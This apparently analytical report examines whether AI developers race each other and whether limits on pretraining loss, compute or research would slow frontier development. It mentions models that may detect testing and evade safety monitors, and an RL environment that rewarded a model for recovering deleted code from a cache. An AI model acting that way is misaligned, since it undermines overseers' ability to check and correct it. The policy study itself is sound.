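Demand alone can explain most of the growth in serving capacity. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A monopolist whose sales had grown twelvefold would also have bought chips as fast as it could. When Anthropic (2026) announced a deal in April for several gigawatts of Google's chips, it gave two reasons, customer demand and its frontier models. Serving capacity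 should not count as racing without evidence that rivals made a company build more than its customers demanded.

Better returns can likewise explain much of the turn to RL. Even with no competitor, any sensible company would favour RL as long as it gave larger gains for the money. The company might also raise its whole research budget, because each dollar now achieves more.

But the returns depend partly on rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with others. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A company with no rivals could have taken longer over its next model and kept its customers. But it would also have kept more of the profit from any improvement, which is a reason to invest more. Economic theory alone doesn't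 settle whether rivals make a developer spend more or less on research.

The companies' own statements offer some evidence about racing. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve its successors, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. That warning is a risk factor, which companies write partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger their lawyers can think of. It shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company has done.

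Stronger evidence of racing comes from leaders who would prefer to go slower. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown even as the company reported faster research. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants most such measures to apply to the whole industry. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did is, by definition, going faster because of them. The weakness of this evidence is that calls for everyone to slow down are easy to make, and a company in the lead would benefit if others agreed.

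Some companies' conduct is evidence against an all-out race. Google supplies Anthropic with chips that its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, then can't use, and Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month. Companies that put beating Anthropic to the frontier above everything else would have kept those chips. However, Google owns a stake in Anthropic, and SpaceX planned a large expansion of Colossus II for its own models. Both companies are better described as weighing the race against other ways of making money.

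### Releases and safety testing

OpenAI releases models more often than it used to. It took 23 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, though it released GPT-4o and o1 in between. After GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the company released GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 by the end of September 2026, about one new number every two months. Version numbers are a poor measure of progress because the company decides which models get a new one. RL also allows frequent updates, since a developer can keep improving the same base model without waiting for another large pretraining run.

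Rivals do influence the timing of some releases. Altman's promise to bring some OpenAI releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 is very direct evidence of this. By Altman's account, OpenAI's research plan did not change.

The clearest account of shorter testing is the Financial Times's April 2025 report that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3 before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which is probably true of many tests. That explanation is less convincing for dangers that people find only by working with a model for a long time. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangers were discovered only after two months.

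Days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for severe risks. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public announcement and a judgement that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The rule still allows OpenAI to take fewer precautions because of what a rival has done. Showing that OpenAI was racing in this way would require a case in which it used the rule.

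Anthropic's record on its own safety threshold is mixed. Its policy requires additional measures once AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, and about a week later that it had. METR's finding may mean that Anthropic was slow to recognise the threshold, but it doesn't show that fear of competitors was the reason, and the company did let outside evaluators check.

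### Whether research itself sped up

If the race had moved away from pretraining, models might improve faster without faster growth in training compute. METR found roughly this at Anthropic after its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

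According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than others.

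*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This split is close to a guess, and results on tasks with clear answers may exaggerate progress on messier work. But METR is more confident in its finding about compute, which seriously weakens the case for judging a developer's pace by its training runs.

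The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may also be a sign of rivalry. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Ordinary companies protect trade secrets too, so secrecy alone is not evidence of racing. There is also a safety argument for the redactions, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up every developer.

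OpenAI describes a similar change. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. In a November follow-up of the same name, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This new and rapidly growing use of computing power speeds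 up research but isn't reflected in the size of a pretraining run.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to an October 2026 article by the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company credited the strong results of one Gemini 4 model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in a few weeks or the company's measurements missed something.

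None of these reports can show why a company wanted to go faster. Even a developer with no rivals would use a tool that doubled its researchers' output. OpenAI gives reasons unrelated to competition, such as cheaper intelligence and automated safety research, and adds that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement by AI.

### Whether the new uses replace the old one

For the race to have "moved", the new kinds of spending must also have taken over from pretraining. RL did so for a time at OpenAI, where GPT-5 relied on it instead of a larger pretraining run. Experiments and research agents also let developers compete in ways that don't depend on the size of a single run.

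But RL works better on a stronger base model, so a developer that wants to stay ahead eventually has to improve both. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, and Anthropic's had kept falling all along. Pretraining thus remained part of the contest, and the new uses added to it. Serving fits the claim worst, because although it pays for research and can free up chips for it, answering a customer doesn't by itself make the next model better.

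The second argument is therefore right that total effort kept growing while OpenAI's flagship runs stayed small, but its conclusion goes further than the evidence. Rivals clearly influenced some of OpenAI's release dates, and probably its testing and the design of GPT-5. For research budgets, the best evidence is that leading developers want to slow down only if others do, which implies some racing but doesn't show how much. Even a complete set of accounts couldn't show that, because no company publishes the budget it would have chosen without rivals.

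## Whether limits on pretraining would slow the contest

The effect of a limit on pretraining would depend on how well reinforcement learning (RL) and inference can replace it. If they are full substitutes, developers would spend more on them and improve their models as fast as before, but if they are poor substitutes, progress would slow. Lawmakers in Europe and California already use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures, though they don't cap it. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic debated something closer to a cap.

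### What the legal thresholds count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model trained with less compute, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users.

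California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer that releases a model above it must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 and the AI Act both count more than pretraining computation toward their thresholds. SB 53 explicitly includes fine-tuning and RL but does not mention synthetic data. A recital in the AI Act says the total covers all computation meant to improve the model before release, which includes RL, and lists synthetic data generation as an example. So a developer can't get under either threshold by moving computation from pretraining to RL.

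Synthetic data could make a difference, however. The model in the earlier worked example takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Suppose a larger model with 500 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens of its training text. By the 2N rule, this took

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

With the synthetic data the total is 1.4 × 10^25, above the European threshold. Without it, the total stays below.

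Neither law counts experiments, failed runs or the computation a model uses after release, so both leave out most of a frontier developer's R&D compute. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would not have counted either, since it was inference on existing models.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | EU threshold (10^25) | California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with its base model | 3 × 10^24 | below | below |
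| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | above | below |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^25 | above | below |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | above | above |

GPT-4.5 is the only model in the table above California's threshold, but OpenAI soon withdrew it, and GPT-5 was better. R1 came close to o1 in mathematics even though it is below both thresholds.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 also used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of them set performance records. Anthropic would still have company-wide duties under SB 53 if one of its larger models, such as Mythos or Fable, exceeded the threshold. But the duty to publish a report on each new model would not apply to the smaller ones.

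Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to ability. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold a year. If the compute required falls as fast, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.6 × 10^24 three years later, below both thresholds. Regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold to cover models of the same ability.

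### Ord's argument about inference

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord makes a more basic objection to compute thresholds. Thresholds work best if a model's abilities are fixed when training ends. If users can improve the results by using more compute for inference, a model that is harmless with a little inference compute may be dangerous with a lot. Ord cites an exchange rate at which 1,000 times as much inference improves performance about as much as 100 times as much training. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, could use 1,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an extreme example, because the exchange rate holds only over a limited range.

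In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* made the related criticism that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced models, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. It also cited growing evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. The criticism of the laws doesn't depend on that claim, which has held up poorly. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

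Ord also expects expensive inference to make open weights less important. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people could afford to run it at its best. Releasing the parameters would bring fewer benefits and dangers, and stealing a closed model's parameters would be worth less. For the same reason, the first AI systems to match human workers might have a smaller immediate effect. A data center that can run 30,000 copies of a model can run only 1,000 if each needs 30 times as much computation to do the job well.

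Falling inference costs weaken this argument. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls fivefold to tenfold a year, so high prices would soon stop giving protection. They never protect against governments or rich criminal groups, and they protect least where one success is enough. For example, someone who uses an open-weight model to write a new piece of malware pays for the inference once and can reuse the malware.

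Open weights also let other companies train a model further. Cursor turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a competitive coding agent by adding its own pretraining and RL, which it could not have done by renting access to the finished model. The European Commission's guidelines partly cover such cases. A company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor would be far above that threshold if its own training made up 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, as one third-hand estimate suggests.

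Regulators can still use a threshold to select models for testing, even if it doesn't predict exactly what a model can do. Testers can then give those models plenty of inference compute. Ord's objection is more serious for untested models below the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, but that power helps only if it knows which ones to look at.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for restraint before he proposed a way to measure it. In an essay on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.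 The same day, OpenAI announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day they worked themselves.

In November Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as one basis for shared limits. Loss reflects improvements in data and methods, which compute thresholds miss. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz preferred it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

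Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to become less reliable, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought.

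OpenAI could reach that range quite soon. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, as it has since February 2026, it would drop from there to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take almost three years. This drop would raise the typical probability of the correct token only from 47 to 50 percent, but even a change that small could matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, pointed out in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

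*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with using pretraining loss as the measure, all of which Pachocki acknowledges. Loss is hard to compare across companies, and it does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability that evaluators could test for. It also misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

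Losses are hard to compare between labs partly because their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well. One divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 200, or 0.2 per character, but only the second would appear to have passed a limit of 0.70 per token. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

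Measuring loss per character solves that problem, but the companies would still need a common test text. OpenAI measures loss on its private code, which it presumably does not want to give to competitors. If it published the code, other developers might train on it, and their models would score better without having improved at anything else.

Developers could also make the loss look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues point out that one could surely build extremely capable models that never use the letter "Z". Such a model could give every token containing a "Z" a probability close to zero, say e^−50. If one token in a thousand contains a "Z", this adds about 0.05 to the average loss, nearly enough to make a model with a loss of 0.70 look like one with a loss of 0.76. Evaluators could catch this trick by looking at individual tokens, but they might miss subtler ones. Davidmanheim thinks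 perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it.

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple limit, under which developers would train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but had three objections to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them. First, loss does not reflect the gains from RL. Second, developers could easily raise it by changing how they train, without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

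Kaplan supports the first objection with scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the accompanying losses for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
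| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan thinks a model with a low loss usually has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss can still be very capable.

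The same figures show that pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. Better pretraining probably accounts for much of that difference, though OpenAI's post-training had also improved. Claude 3.6 scored 3 points above Claude 3.5, and Claude 3.7, the first Claude model with an extended reasoning mode, scored 7 points above Claude 3.6.

Radar Digital notes two limits to the comparison. The two companies measure loss on different data, so the OpenAI rows cannot be compared with the Claude rows. The AECI scores come from tests with different settings, which could matter a good deal for reasoning models because their scores depend on how much they write. Still, a 22-point gap between two models with the same loss is too large for settings alone to explain.

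A more serious weakness is that all seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, when developers could multiply RL compute tenfold for very little money. Kaplan's data show that RL can raise ability a great deal at constant loss when RL compute starts from almost nothing, but they are weaker evidence of what another 22 points would cost a developer today.

### How far effort would move to RL

Kaplan's third objection is a version of the general argument that if a rule restricts one input but not its substitutes, companies buy more of the substitutes. A developer that is not allowed to improve its pretraining still has competitors, so it will use its chips and researchers for RL, synthetic data for RL and inference. The limit would then change how models improve more than how fast they improve.

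OpenAI's recent history is the closest thing to a test. Its flagship base models barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, much as they might have under a cap, while its reasoning models improved quickly. A limit in mid-2024 that barred pretraining to a lower loss than GPT-4o's would have done almost nothing to stop o1 or o3. On this evidence, the displacement argument was right about 2024.

The argument that limits on pretraining would not slow the contest is less convincing for 2026, because better pretraining makes RL more productive, as Shen and colleagues found with chess models and a small language model. A developer under a cap could move its money to RL, but would get less for each dollar than a developer with a better base model.

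Suppose each tenfold increase in RL adds 4 points to the capped model's score on some test. Without the cap, the developer could train a base model that starts 5 points higher and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, so ten times as much RL would bring a total gain of 10 points. Getting the same gain from the capped model would take 2.5 tenfold increases, or about 316 times as much RL.

If the capped developer's last RL run cost $1 million, it can match the uncapped one for $316 million. If that run cost $100 million, it would need about $32 billion. The developer could easily get around the cap in the first case, but the cost would be prohibitive in the second. These slopes are invented, and better tasks or methods could make RL cheaper, but the calculation shows why a cap would restrict developers more as they use up the cheap gains from RL. OpenAI's return to improving pretraining in 2026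 suggests that it no longer considered RL a full substitute.

Ivanov's study of open-weight models allows a crude estimate of the slowdown. Roughly half the progress in those models came without any improvement in loss, so a pretraining limit that removed only the other half would cut the rate of progress by about half. Developers would put more effort into RL, which would make the reduction smaller, but the returns to RL should decline without better base models, which would make it larger over time. The study wasn't designed to predict how companies would behave under a limit.

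Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would use a temporary cap to find better ways to train. They could test ideas on small models and apply them all once the limit ended. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in early 2026, if gw is right that its sudden improvement in pretraining came from two years of accumulated ideas. Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A cap that lasted until then might delay stronger models by less time than it was in force.

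More RL could also bring dangers. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In a mild example of what a flawed environment can reward, Cursor's model learned to recover deleted code from a cache. The size of this extra risk depends on how well RL can substitute for pretraining. If RL works poorly without better pretraining, a cap on pretraining gives developers less reason to expand RL.

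### Other ways to slow development

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others. Faisal describes three: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results, including results for models that outsiders cannot use.

A capability score taken after training would have placed o3 above GPT-4.5, as a sensible limit should. But a developer could use loss to predict whether a planned run would cross the limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A capability score comes only after the developer has made the model and has a strong incentive to use it. Companies could also manipulate the score by tuning a model to do badly on the chosen tests, or by giving it too little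 inference to show what it can do.

Amodei's proposals deal more directly with AI that improves itself. He first called on developers to pace the frontier in September 2026, and published a second essay around the start of December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, organises its proposals for legislation under five principles:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
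- embedded evaluators who have access like that of employees;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors;
- pacing the frontier.

Faisal describes a proposal for companies to wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a company trains a model, uses it for a month of research and then starts the next one, and the whole cycle takes three months. A 30-day wait would lengthen it to four months. The effect would be much smaller if older models could do most of that research during the wait.

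Anthropic has also acted on its own by delaying its next pretraining run. Faisal reports a six-week delay in late November over concerns about self-improvement. The company's prospectus describes a delay of more than a month to protect the model's parameters from theft. If both accounts describe the same delay, Anthropic may have had both reasons, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

Some critics think the limit should apply to research rather than finished models. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limiting only the models a company trains lets algorithmic progress accumulate. Competitors could also steal these advances, which might end the slowdown abruptly. He prefers caps on compute, followed by delays before deployment. Davidmanheim agrees that limiting pretraining alone would not be enough, and would first halt all training until developers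 have agreed on rules.

A cap on research compute would cover pretraining, RL and experiments together, so a developer could not evade it by moving work between them, but it could relabel work to put it outside the cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to prevent this with a broad definition. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they don't go that far because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety work and for giving outsiders access to models.

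| Limit on | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|
| Pretraining FLOP | Expand RL and inference, improve data and methods |
| Pretraining loss | Expand RL and inference, reach the same loss more cheaply |
| Total training FLOP, including RL | Run more experiments, expand inference, improve methods |
| Capability score after training | Develop methods for later models, manipulate the tests |
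| Research compute | Improve methods within the cap, relabel research |
| Early use of new models for research | Train larger models, do research with older ones |

No limit in the table stops people from having better ideas, but a cap on research compute would make those ideas slower to test. That makes it the hardest of these limits to get around by moving effort elsewhere, provided auditors can see how a company uses its chips. Anthropic has at least begun to track the relevant figures, since its September measurements included compute allocation.

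### What each company stands to gain

OpenAI has its own reasons to favor a limit based on loss. Without an adjustment for tokens, Anthropic's models would appear closer to the limit than they are. A limit slightly beyond OpenAI's current position would also let the company continue for a while and then stop rivals from overtaking it in pretraining. But if OpenAI is already ahead in pretraining, it would reach the limit first. Its chart also shows competitors where it stands, a disadvantage that Pachocki acknowledges and accepts. Altman supported the proposal and connected it to a commitment AI companies made under a White House accord to establish safety standards.

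Anthropic's interests are equally mixed. It has postponed a larger pretraining run until January 2027, and a limit on loss might prevent that run. Publishing how little compute its models need also advertises its efficiency to investors before a share offering. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored at or near the top of Epoch AI's index in November, so a limit on capability scores could restrict Anthropic as early as any other developer. A wait before using new models for research would also set Anthropic back, because AI assistance has sped up its research so much.

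Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to loss, and Kaplan has since named several measures. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki has yet proposed a specific number for the whole industry, though Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 comes close. Until the companies agree on a number, each can support a limit in principle without knowing whether it would be the first to stop.
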